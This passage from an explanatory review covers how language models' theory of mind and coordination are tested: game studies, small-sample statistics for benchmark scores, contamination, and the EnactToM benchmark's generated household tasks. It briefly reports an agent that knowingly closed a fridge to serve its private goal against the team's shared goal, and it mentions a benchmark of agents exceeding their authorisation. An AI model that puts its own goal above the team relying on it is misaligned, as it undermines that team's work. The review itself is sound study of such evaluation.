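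Some models failed to give useful signals, and others failed to use the signals they received. With the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5, Marie usually moved and looked towards the treasure when she was supposed to help, but this had almost no effect on where her partner went. In one trial with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Marie named the correct box, and her partner acknowledged it but then took a single step towards the other box.

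In that trial, a model clearly failed to act on what it had just been told, but the study can't show how common this is. The prompt includes a description of each agent's beliefs and preferences, and the researchers didn't score separate questions about beliefs. A model might therefore fail because it misunderstood its partner or because it was bad at moving around the room. When Yan and colleagues replaced the picture with a blank image, an 8-billion-parameter InternVL model gave much clearer signals in one of the helping conditions, where its score for moving towards the treasure rose from 0.04 to 0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1.

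The study also has no human comparison and tests only open models with at most 15 billion parameters. Much larger models might do better.

### Asking for the prediction first

If models don't use their predictions unprompted, a simple remedy is to ask them for a prediction before they act. Elif Akata and colleagues tried this in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). Their games included Battle of the Sexes, in which people often take turns getting their preferred option. According to Riemer and colleagues, GPT-4 took turns only when prompted to consider its own prediction of the other player's move.

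Riemer and colleagues tried the same approach, with mixed results. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it reduced Mixtral's regret from 0.881 to between 0.643 and 0.676. But in Battle of the Sexes, Llama 3's regret rose from 1.391 to 3.437 when the prompt included predictions that were right 88.9% of the time. Following those predictions would have kept its regret to 0.795 per round.

More accurate predictions also helped Mixtral surprisingly little. Its regret was 0.676 when 58.7% of the predictions in its prompt were right and 0.643 when 92.0% were right. The regret of a player who used the predictions would have fallen much more, from 0.619 to 0.119.

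Agashe and colleagues tested a similar step in full games with GPT-4-turbo. Before choosing an action, the model wrote an interpretation of its partner's actions or position, which has the same purpose as a prediction but is not quite one.

| Game | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, average score out of 25 | 10.33 | 13.33 |
| Collab Escape, share of games won | 0.50 | 0.83 |
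| Collab Capture, share of games won | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collab Capture, average turns | 4.75 | 3.5 |

The apparently large improvement in Collab Escape probably comes from only two games. The researchers ran three trials from each of two starting positions, both with and without the step, so the model won three of six games without it and five of six with it. If the step had no effect and the model would have won eight of the twelve games anyway, at least five of those wins would fall in the group with the step about 27% of the time by chance.

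The Hanabi result is stronger but also rests on few games, apparently three in each condition, judging by the averages. If the reported margins of 0.88 are standard errors, the 3-point difference is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is promising but not conclusive with so few games. Another step, in which the model checked its chosen action for serious mistakes, apparently helped more. With neither step, the average score was 4.33.

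The step might help more in Hanabi than in Collab Capture because a Hanabi player has to interpret hints, while players in Collab Capture can see where everyone is. Agashe and colleagues didn't test it in Overcooked-AI because it would have added cost and delay, and they expected little benefit.

Zhou and colleagues had more success with a longer prompt that asked GPT-4 to predict what problems each character would face and then consider which action would help. The share of correct choices rose from 50% to 71%, while more general prompts for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. They also found that incorrect predictions made the models' choices worse, which is evidence that the predictions influenced the choices.

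When predicting first helps, the prediction may give the model useful information. But the question also signals that the partner matters, and writing an answer gives the model more time to reason. Researchers could separate these effects by asking the model an equally long question about the kitchen instead. If that helps just as much, the benefit doesn't come from the prediction itself.

### Three possible explanations

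Suppose a model sends Alice for an onion when Bob is about to fill the pot. The model may be unable to predict Bob's action, it may predict it only when asked, or it may predict it but not use the prediction to choose Alice's action.

Researchers can distinguish these explanations by giving the model different amounts of help.

| | Can't predict Bob | Can predict Bob but doesn't unless asked | Doesn't connect the prediction to its choice |
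|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for Alice's action | Wrong action | Wrong action | Wrong action |
| Asked about Bob first | Wrong prediction, wrong action | Right prediction, right action | Right prediction, wrong action |
| Told what Bob will do | Right action | Right action | Wrong action |

The same reasoning applies to the step from beliefs to predictions, where the evidence suggests that models can make the step but often don't. A single reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score on SimpleToM to 96.9%, nearly as high as its awareness score. Telling models to focus on what characters knew also helped in the study by Yang and colleagues, covered earlier.

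The main objection is that the reminder may let a model answer correctly without predicting what Mary would do. If the prompt has just stated that Mary doesn't know about the mould, a model can rule out "report the mould" simply because it mentions mould. Saxena and colleagues also caution that improvement with help doesn't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that continued failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. GPT-4o's judgement score was low even with the reminder, which suggests that some models needed more than prompting.

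Rock, Paper, Scissors provides some evidence of a missing connection between predictions and actions. Mixtral played almost equally badly with good predictions and poor ones, and Llama 3 still made mistakes when the prompt included the partner's move. But Llama 3 also couldn't find the right move from the payoffs alone, so it may have been unable to work out a best response. The table above doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, since both lead to the wrong action when the model correctly predicts Bob's move or is given it.

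Researchers could also ask the model, outside the game, which option earns the most against J. If it answers correctly but still plays the wrong option during the game, it has the necessary ability but isn't using it. In the kitchen, the equivalent question is what the team will need once Bob has filled the pot.

Researchers could also give the model a false prediction, such as that Bob will take his onion to the other pot. A model that uses the prediction should send Alice for an onion. If it still sends her for a plate, its choice probably came from a habit or from its own reading of the scene.

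The explanation may also differ between models. Mistral Large 2 nearly followed its predictions in Rock, Paper, Scissors, and the distilled reasoning model played well despite poor predictions. The experiments on acting in games used models from 2025 or earlier. They are better evidence that a model's actions can fail to follow from its predictions than of how often this happens in the latest models. A later section covers EnactToM, which makes a similar comparison with newer models in a shared household task.

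### When a person makes the decision

A model's failure to act on its own predictions doesn't matter if it only has to provide them. Suppose a head chef asks a model which cook is likely to fall behind, then decides whom to help. The model only needs to predict correctly. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough for uses like this. They consider such uses most valuable when the AI has information that the person lacks.

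The paper gives two reasons why testing only predictions would be a mistake. People often want a recommendation along with the prediction, and they tend to give a system more freedom to act as they come to trust it. For example, after months of predicting cooks' actions well, an assistant may seem ready to assign their jobs, even though its record shows only that it can predict.

The reply also doesn't justify tests that only ask about beliefs. The chef needs to know what a cook will do, and Gu and colleagues showed that a model can be right about what somebody knows and wrong about what they will do next. A test for this use should therefore ask what the partner will do. It should also use the chef's wording, since Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when the researchers asked it a question instead of having it continue a record.

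## How much a small hand-picked test set can show

A model that gets 16 of 18 scenarios right scores 89%, but it might score quite differently on another 18. Part of the difference would be random error, because some scenarios happen to suit the model and it may answer the same question differently next time. Adding scenarios reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce selection error, which comes from how researchers choose the moments to ask about. A set of 10,000 scenarios chosen in the same way would be just as unrepresentative as the 18.

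### The margin of error on one score

Researchers usually express random error as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that if the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. The true rate is the share of scenarios the model would get right if it were tested on an unlimited number of similar ones.

The textbook method assumes that scores from repeated tests follow a bell curve. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the 95% confidence interval is *s* ± 1.96√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). The central limit theorem justifies this normal approximation only for large samples. With 16 of 18 correct, the interval extends past 100%, and with 18 of 18 it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model never makes mistakes.

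The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every true rate *p* that satisfies |*s* − *p*| ≤ 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so the margin depends on the possible true rate rather than the observed score. If the true rate is 83%, for example, the margin for 18 questions is just over 17 points. A perfect score is 17 points higher than 83%, so the interval for a perfect score includes 83%.

| Correct | Score | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
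|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 18 | 89% | 74% to 103% | 67% to 97% |
| 17 of 18 | 94% | 84% to 105% | 74% to 99% |
| 18 of 18 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 82% to 100% |
| 36 of 66 | 55% | 43% to 67% | 43% to 66% |
| 26 of 66 | 39% | 28% to 51% | 29% to 51% |

(A more cautious method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, puts the lower limit for 18 of 18 at 81%.)

The first three rows are illustrations, since GPT-4's exact score in 2023 is unknown. If "almost perfect" meant 16 or 17 correct, GPT-4's true rate of correct answers could have been from about two thirds to 99%. The last two rows are close to GPT-4-turbo's results on CoordinationQA for theory of mind and planning.

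In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated results with known true rates. They generated 20,000 sets of results at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the results, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

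The normal interval is less reliable when the true rate is near 100%. A model with a true rate of 90% will get all 18 questions right about 15% of the time, and when it does, the normal interval will not contain the true rate. Overall, the normal interval contains the true rate in about 84% of such tests, compared with 97% for the Wilson interval.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for a single score. The Bayesian method starts by treating every true rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. For a score of 16 out of 18, it also gives 67% to 97%. They prefer Bayesian methods for comparing models and for questions that come in related groups, where the alternatives they tried did badly on small sets.

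### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same scenarios, only the scenarios that exactly one of them gets right help show which model is better. McNemar's exact test uses only these disagreements. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The chance that five disagreements all favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for a significant result. With six disagreements, the chance is 3.1%, which is below the threshold.

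A significant result therefore takes at least six disagreements, all in favour of one model. In an 18-scenario set, that is a gap of 33 percentage points. The same gap isn't significant if any disagreements go the other way. For example, if one model wins seven disagreements and loses one, the probability rises to 7.0%.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a made-up comparison on 20 problems. One method gets 15 right and the other 8. They disagree on nine problems, and the better method is right on eight of those. The probability is 3.9%, so a gap of 35 percentage points only just passes.

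Smaller gaps are usually not statistically significant. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini were 14.3 points apart when the information in the prompt was incomplete, but a gap at least that large would occur 39% of the time if the two models were equally good. These figures are consistent with a set of 28 questions in which only one model was right on 12, one model on eight of them and the other on four.

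#### How many scenarios a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, point out that for two models on the same questions, power depends on how often the models agree as well as on the gap between them. If *d* is the share of scenarios on which they disagree and *g* is the true gap, the number needed for 80% power is approximately:

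*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

For a 10-point gap and disagreement on a fifth of scenarios, this gives 155.

| Models disagree on | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of scenarios | 312 | 77 | impossible |
| 20% of scenarios | 626 | 155 | 37 |
| 30% of scenarios | 940 | 234 | 57 |

The exact test needs slightly more scenarios. With 20% disagreement, it would detect a 10-point gap only about 35% of the time with 66 scenarios and about 2% of the time with 18.

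When a small test finds a significant difference, the measured difference is probably exaggerated. Card and colleagues explain that only unusually large observed gaps can reach significance in a small sample. In the 18-scenario set, every significant gap is at least 33 points, so a true gap of 10 points would appear more than three times its true size whenever the test detected it.

Researchers can at least state a small benchmark's limits in advance. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorisation, has 45 scenarios. It includes a table of the smallest statistically significant gap for each plausible number of disagreements, and the effect size that the test would detect 80% of the time.

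Paired results also matter when comparing one model's scores on two kinds of question. GPT-4-turbo got about 36 of CoordinationQA's theory-of-mind questions right and at most 26 of the planning questions. Suppose it got 26. If it also got the theory-of-mind question right in all 26 of those scenarios, there would be ten scenarios where it got only one of the two questions right, always the theory-of-mind one. The probability of a split at least that uneven would be 0.2% if the two kinds of question were equally hard. If the two results were unrelated, there would be about 34 such scenarios, split 22 to 12, and the probability would be 12%. The published totals fit both cases, so they don't establish that planning was harder for this model.

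### Repeated trials and related questions

Agashe and colleagues asked each CoordinationQA question three times, which produced 198 answers for each type of question. Those answers provide less information than 198 answers about different scenarios would, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

Repeats are still useful because models can be surprisingly inconsistent. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of Claude Opus 5 on 18 flawed problems. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. If the two runs had come from different models, a reader might have mistaken the seven disagreements for differences in what the models understood.

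*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how much repeating each question improves a score's precision. In one example, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Under that assumption, running 66 scenarios three times each is as informative as running about 119 scenarios once. The interval for GPT-4-turbo's theory-of-mind score would then be about 46% to 63%. Treating all 198 answers as independent would give 48% to 61%, which is too narrow.

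Miller also gives a formula for the smallest gap between two models that a test would detect with 80% power. With the same assumption, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' chances of success on each question, the formula gives these figures.

| Scenarios | Trials of each | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 1 | 22 points |
| 66 | 3 | 15 points |
| 66 | 10 | 12 points |
| 66 | Unlimited | 10 points |
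| 198 | 1 | 13 points |

Ten trials of 66 scenarios take 660 answers but can detect only slightly smaller gaps than one trial of 198 scenarios, which takes 198. No number of trials on the same 66 scenarios gets the detectable gap much below 10 points, because repeats don't show how the models would do on other scenarios.

#### Three questions about one scenario

The same problem arises if researchers combine CoordinationQA's three question types into one score out of 198. A model that misreads a kitchen may get all three questions about it wrong. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a scenario are no more alike than results from different scenarios, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of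 independent questions. With three questions about each of 66 scenarios, that number is 198 if ρ is 0, 99 if ρ is 0.5 and 66 if ρ is 1.

Miller found that the correction roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but increased it by only about 10% on another reading test.

Near-copies of a scenario cause the same trouble. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied maths problems generated by changing details in templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only about half the time. By the formula, those 100 problems gave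 about as much information as 13 independent ones. Making ten versions of the nearly full pot by moving Bob around would probably cause a similar loss.

CoordinationQA has another level of grouping, because its 66 scenarios come from four games. This matters if the score is meant to describe coordination in general. If each game supplied the same number of scenarios, and scenarios from the same game were as weakly related as the coding tasks from the same software project in Qiu's study (ρ about 0.037), the 66 would be equivalent to about 42 independent scenarios. If they were as closely related as the maths variants, the 66 would be equivalent to about five. Four games are also too few to measure how much scores vary from game to game. When Qiu estimated this kind of variation from only two software projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time.

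Adding scenarios also doesn't reduce errors that come from the choice of prompt or settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points. Researchers who use a single prompt can report a narrow interval around a score that another reasonable wording would have changed a lot.

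### Different numbers of options

Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right but 8% of 13-option questions. If a model scores 40% on both kinds, and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows about 20% of the answers to the four-option questions and 35% of the others. A combined score hides this difference. It would also rise if the researchers cut some of the 13-option questions to four options, even though the model was no better.

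When questions have different numbers of options, the right baseline is the average of the chances of guessing each one correctly. Researchers can report accuracy separately for each number of options, or subtract the baseline from the overall accuracy and divide the result by 1 minus the baseline. This correction assumes that a model that can't work out the answer picks each option with equal probability. In practice, it may rule out half the options or choose a plausible wrong one every time, so the corrected figure is only a rough guide to how often the model can work out the answer.

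### What a hand-picked score describes

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguish two meanings of a score in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the set, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

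The intervals above concern generalised accuracy. If a model always gives the same answers, its score of 16 out of 18 on these scenarios is certain. The uncertainty is about other scenarios, and calculating it requires treating the 18 as a random sample from some population. Because the researchers picked the scenarios by hand, the best candidate for that population is the set of moments they would have noticed, considered pivotal and kept because they thought the answer was clear. It doesn't include all the moments in a game, or even all the difficult ones.

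The following figures are invented to illustrate how much this can matter. An answer counts as right if it is the action that would have worked best with the actual partner.

| Kind of moment | Share of the game | Model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 95% |
| Pivotal, with a clear answer | 7% | 80% |
| Pivotal, but ambiguous | 3% | 40% |

This model is right 92% of the time over the whole game and 68% of the time in pivotal moments. It would score 80% on a test with only clear pivotal moments. With 6,600 such scenarios, the confidence interval would be about 79% to 81%, a narrow range that includes neither 92% nor 68%.

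Hand-picking the test moments can also reverse the ranking of two models. A second model might be right in 99% of routine moments, 70% of clear pivotal ones and 40% of ambiguous ones. It would make 48 mistakes per 1,000 moments, compared with 77 for the first model, but it would score lower on the test. The first model could still be the better partner if mistakes in pivotal moments hurt the team much more than mistakes in routine ones.

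Dropping ambiguous scenarios is reasonable when there is no defensible answer key. But partners are often ambiguous in real games, and a good player still has to do something sensible. Researchers can partly address this by reporting how many scenarios they dropped. Suppose they started with 86 scenarios and kept 66, and a model got 53 of those right. Its score would be 80%, but on all 86 it could have scored anywhere from 62% to 85%, depending on how it did on the 20 that were dropped.

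Selection also affects the human score, because Agashe and colleagues made sure that people could solve all 18 scenarios. Suppose one person answers a long list of candidate scenarios and gets 90% right, and the researchers remove the rest. That person has a perfect score on the final set, but if the mistakes were random slips, a second person with the same ability would still get only about 90%. A fair human comparison needs new people who answer after the researchers have finalized the set.

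These practices are also common outside tests of coordination. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their questions, 32.4% included a comparison with humans, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Tuning prompts and publishing questions

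Even after the scenarios are final, researchers can exaggerate a model's score by trying several prompts and reporting the best result. Suppose they try ten wordings, and the model's true success rate is 75% with each. If the results were independent, the best of the ten scores on 18 scenarios would average about 90%. Real results would be less independent because the prompts are all tested on the same scenarios, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller.

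Picking the best of several attempts also raises the score of random guessing. With 18 four-option questions, one random guesser averages 25%, but the best of ten averages 41%. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of several prompts with the best of the same number of random guessers. They tested six small models on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompts. More than 20% of the best results that beat ordinary guessing did not beat this stronger baseline.

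The safest approach is to develop the prompt on separate scenarios and use the test set only once. If researchers refine the prompt while watching one model, the wording may suit that model best, even when every model gets the same prompt.

Publishing the questions creates a different risk, known as contamination. A later model may be trained on them and reproduce the answers from memory, or its developers may adjust their methods until it does well on that test. Agashe and colleagues published their code, and the CoordinationQA paper prints several questions in full. Publication also lets other researchers find mistakes, such as a disputed answer key. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions hidden and checking whether models were trained on the public ones.

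NIST began a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps whole datasets hidden from model developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. With a small test, though, it is hard to detect memorisation by comparing scores on public and hidden scenarios. If a model got all 18 public scenarios right, its score on 18 hidden ones would have to fall to 13 before the difference was statistically significant, so researchers could fail to detect that it had memorised several answers.

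### When a small set is enough

A small test set can still reveal specific failures. Knott and colleagues designed their situations as unit tests, and a programmer doesn't need a random sample of inputs to learn that a program crashes on one of them. If a model sends Alice for a plate in all 20 trials, whether Bob is holding the last onion or a plate, researchers have found a failure they can examine, try to fix and test again. They can't tell from this how often the failure would affect a real game, but they may not need that information.

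A small set can also detect very large differences. If one model gets 17 of 18 right and another gets 8, the exact test gives a p-value of at most about 0.01, however their mistakes overlap. A small set is therefore enough to rule out a clearly unsuitable model, but not to choose between two good ones.

Checking each item carefully can greatly reduce the number of items a test needs. Suppose two models answer two-option questions, disagree on a fifth of them and have a true gap of 10 points. With correct answer keys, a comparison needs 155 questions. If 20% of the keys are wrong, the model that answered incorrectly gets the credit on those questions whenever the two disagree. The expected gap shrinks to 6 points, and the comparison needs about 434 questions. If one model makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the keys, adding questions will only make the wrong result look more certain.

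Agashe and colleagues accept that hand-picking limits the size of CoordinationQA but consider it important for reliable results. Bean and colleagues argue that a smaller, well-designed set can be a more valid measure than a larger one, but they mean sets built with better sampling, such as random or stratified sampling. A hand-picked set may not be representative, even with a careful answer key.

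Expert labels can also be too expensive for a large set. Bowyer and colleagues cite a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. They advise using suitable intervals for small, specialised sets, and don't suggest abandoning such sets.

### A checklist for reading a reported score

- Turn the percentage back into a count of distinct scenarios. Don't count repeated trials or several questions about one scenario as extra scenarios.
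- Calculate a Wilson interval if the report doesn't give one.
- For two models on the same scenarios, look for the number of disagreements and how they split. Fewer than six can't give a significant result.
- Compare the score with guessing, taking into account the number of options for each question.
- Find out who chose the scenarios, how many they dropped and why.
- Check whether the human score came from people who had no part in choosing the scenarios.
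- Ask whether the researchers tried several prompts on the test questions, and whether the questions were public before the model's training ended.

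## Building larger sets with generated and checked scenarios

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, which is one reason the early sets were small. Juneja and colleagues had a language model write the scenarios for their benchmark, EnactToM, and used software to check them. The benchmark appeared in May 2026 and has 300 tasks. Two of its creators, Saaket Agashe and Xin Eric Wang, also worked on the 18-scenario set of 2023.

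Each team, usually of two or three agents, has to move objects and open or close furniture in the simulated home described earlier. Agents have private information and can send only a few messages. Some agents also can't enter certain rooms, and 172 of the tasks limit who can message whom. Half the tasks are cooperative. In the other half, agents also have private goals, so those tasks aren't pure coordination games.

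### From a formal goal to a finished task

A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, builds each task. It starts by writing the goal in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, as a list of physical conditions such as "the bowl is on the table". When the coding agent wrote the story first, it often invented requirements that software couldn't check, such as the agents feeling satisfied with the arrangement.

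The coding agent then adds conditions about knowledge, such as "Alice knows that the cabinet is open". These can be nested, as in "Alice knows that Bob knows that the cabinet is open". The researchers choose the depth of nesting, up to three levels.

Next, it derives the text the agents will see. They all get a general description, such as "reset the house for inspection", and each gets secrets with some of the details. One agent might learn which cabinet to use, and another that it can't enter the kitchen. The secrets must not include a plan for coordinating. In early versions they did, and the agents could succeed by following instructions without thinking about each other. When the researchers later relaxed this rule as an experiment, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

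Software checks that the goal is well formed, that every object exists in the home and that the nesting is as deep as requested. Two language models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2, then separately score the task from 0 to 1 on eight criteria, such as whether the team needs every agent. A task passes if its average is at least 0.65, no score is below 0.5 and both models agree. The researchers used two models because GPT-5.2 rarely flagged secrets that gave away a plan, and Kimi-K2.5 accepted restrictions that made no difference to the task.

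A team of agents also attempts each task with every secret revealed to everyone. If the team fails, the coding agent has to revise the task or start again. Without this test, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. The test also helps to separate theory of mind from household skills, because a lack of theory of mind doesn't explain why an agent that knows everything can't find the bowl.

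To make new tasks difficult, the researchers show the coding agent examples that recent models have attempted. Tasks that GPT-5.4, Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed made up 80% of the examples for the standard half of the benchmark and 90% for the hard half. New tasks can serve as examples in later rounds, so the benchmark can get harder as models improve.

The coding agent made about 13 attempts for every task the researchers kept. Each kept task cost about $9.70, and all 300 cost roughly $2,900.

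### Who knows that the bowl is on the table?

Juneja and colleagues work through an example with two agents, called Alice and Bob here. Bob is in a room with a bowl and a table, and he can send Alice two messages. The goal has three conditions:

- The bowl is on the table.
- The cabinet is open.
- Alice knows that Bob knows that the bowl is on the table.

The last condition can be written as K_Alice(K_Bob(the bowl is on the table)), where K means "knows". Its depth is 2 because it has two nested Ks. Of the 300 tasks, 112 have a depth of 1, so their formal goals only require agents to learn facts about the home, not what another agent knows. The agents may still have to work out who needs which fact.

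Ordinary planning software can't handle statements about what someone knows, so a program replaces each statement with a true-or-false variable. It then adds actions that can make these variables true.

| Action | When it is possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bob sees the bowl | The bowl is on the table | Bob knows that it is there |
| Bob tells Alice about the bowl | Bob knows, and has a message left | Alice knows that it is there |
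| Bob tells Alice that he knows | Bob knows, and has a message left | Alice knows that Bob knows |

A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies the whole goal. In the sample plan, Bob puts the bowl on the table and sees it there. He uses one message to tell Alice that the bowl is on the table and the other to tell her that he knows this. Somebody also opens the cabinet. Under these rules, Bob could skip the first message, because the goal only requires Alice to know that he knows where the bowl is. In ordinary conversation, "I've put the bowl on the table" would tell her both things.

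#### What the planner can't check

The planner proves that a solution exists, but it has access to every secret and chooses both agents' actions, so it can't verify that a partner would act as the plan requires. A real Bob might not realise that Alice needs to hear from him, or he might use his messages on something else. The plan also depends on Alice understanding and believing whatever he tells her.

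The run with all secrets revealed has a similar weakness, because nobody has to work out what a partner knows. When the researchers test models with private secrets, they allow twice as many turns and messages as in that run, but neither check shows that this is enough. Human teams working under the same limits would provide better evidence.

The formal depth can also be wrong. Juneja and colleagues checked 50 tasks by hand and found one where both agents could see the furniture, so neither had to rely on the other. With 49 of 50 correct, the 95% interval for the share of valid tasks is about 90% to nearly 100%.

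A larger limitation is that the knowledge conditions don't count towards task success. In the example, the team succeeds once the bowl is on the table and the cabinet is open, even if Bob never contacts Alice. A task therefore tests functional theory of mind only if the agents need each other's information to meet the physical conditions. The coding agent's instructions require at least one action that depends on such information, and the judges look for one, but the planner doesn't prove that the task contains one.

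### Task success and belief reports

Juneja and colleagues tested seven models, running each task three times. They measured functional theory of mind by task completion, and literal theory of mind by questions at the end of each run, such as what agent 2 would report about whether cabinet 31 is open. The table shows the average success rate per run.

| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: beliefs | Hard: tasks | Hard: beliefs |
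|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

(The last three models have some missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures, so their true rates may be higher.)

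On the standard split, Gemini-Flash succeeded in all three runs on 22.5% of tasks, Gemini-Pro on 12.5%, GPT-5.4 on 5.0%, and the other four models on 0%. On the hard split, no model succeeded in all three runs of any task.

The main result is that models scored 0.0% on the hard tasks but averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues correctly describe the 45.0% as an average in the abstract, but in the introduction they write that models answered "up to 45.0%" of the questions correctly. The highest of the seven scores is 63.3%.

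The headline figures also use two different measures. The 0.0% is the rate of success in all three runs, while the 45.0% is the rate for single runs. The comparison is 5.2% with 45.0% for single runs, and 0.0% with about 16% for success in all three, so the gap is large on either measure but smaller than in the headline.

On the standard split, the average scores for belief questions and task completion were nearly the same, and both Gemini models scored higher on task completion. Gemini-Flash completed the task in 42.5% of runs but answered the belief questions correctly in only 27.5%. The evidence for a general gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them therefore comes mainly from the hard split. Oddly, the average belief score more than doubled on that split, where the tasks were supposed to be harder.

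The two percentages could differ even if models always acted on their beliefs. A belief question already gives the agent the statement and the object, so the agent mainly has to choose between true, false and unknown, and it can sometimes guess correctly. Completing a task requires several agents to do their parts. If three agents each did so 70% of the time, independently, the team would succeed 34% of the time.

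Even so, on the hard split, Gemini-Pro answered the belief questions correctly in 76 runs but completed the task in only 8, so in at least 68 runs it was right about beliefs but the team failed. The questions come at the end, so some of these failures may have happened because an agent learned what its partner knew too late to use the information.

### Forty tasks, not 150

Each split has 150 tasks, but the results appear to come from only 40 of them. The overall shares of tasks solved in all three runs, or in at least one, are all multiples of 2.5%, which is one task in 40. The figures for cooperative tasks are multiples of 1/22 and those for mixed tasks are multiples of 1/18, which suggests 22 cooperative and 18 mixed tasks, or 40 in total. The reported standard error for Gemini-Pro's 39.2% is 4.5 points, as expected for three runs of 40 tasks. Three runs of all 150 tasks would give a standard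 error of 2.3 points.

If a model fails at least one of its three runs on every task, the Wilson interval for its true rate of succeeding in all three goes up to about 9% with 40 tasks and 2.5% with 150. Cost doesn't seem to explain the smaller sample, since running all 150 tasks three times with GPT-5.4, the most expensive model, would have cost about $115.

The zeros also add little information to the low averages. Gemini-Pro succeeded in 8 of its 120 runs on the hard split, each time on a different task. If it had a 6.7% chance of success in every run, the probability of three successes on at least one of the 40 tasks would be about 1%. When success is this rare, requiring it in all three runs can't distinguish a weak model from a slightly better one, though the requirement is sensible for a reliable household robot.

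The small sample also makes the Gemini reversal uncertain. Gemini-Flash's 15-point difference would be about 2.5 times its standard error if all the runs were independent, but runs of the same task are not independent.

### Why the teams failed

Juneja and colleagues read through 40 failed runs and attributed 37 of them to problems with coordination and knowledge. In one run, an agent clearly failed to consider what the others didn't know. It knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 but worked on other jobs for 15 turns before telling anyone. Meanwhile, a teammate guessed cabinet 40, and another agent put the frame there. The correction arrived when the run was almost over.

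Other cases are less convincing. In one, a teammate was supposed to know that a fridge was open, but the agent who opened it never told them. This can't have caused the failure, since only physical conditions count toward success. A more likely cause is that the team was still looking for a bottle near the end.

In one task with private goals, the team needed the fridge open, but one agent's private goal was to have it closed. The agent announced that it would close the fridge and then did. Juneja and colleagues explain this as a failure to anticipate how teammates would respond, but the agent may have understood its teammates and put its own goal first. Juneja and colleagues also state that private goals don't directly conflict with the shared goal, but in this example they do.

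### Keeping the tasks that models fail

EnactToM's scores are low partly because of how Juneja and colleagues chose the tasks. Besides using failed tasks as examples, they normally accept a new task only if a target model fails it when the secrets are private and succeeds when they are all revealed.

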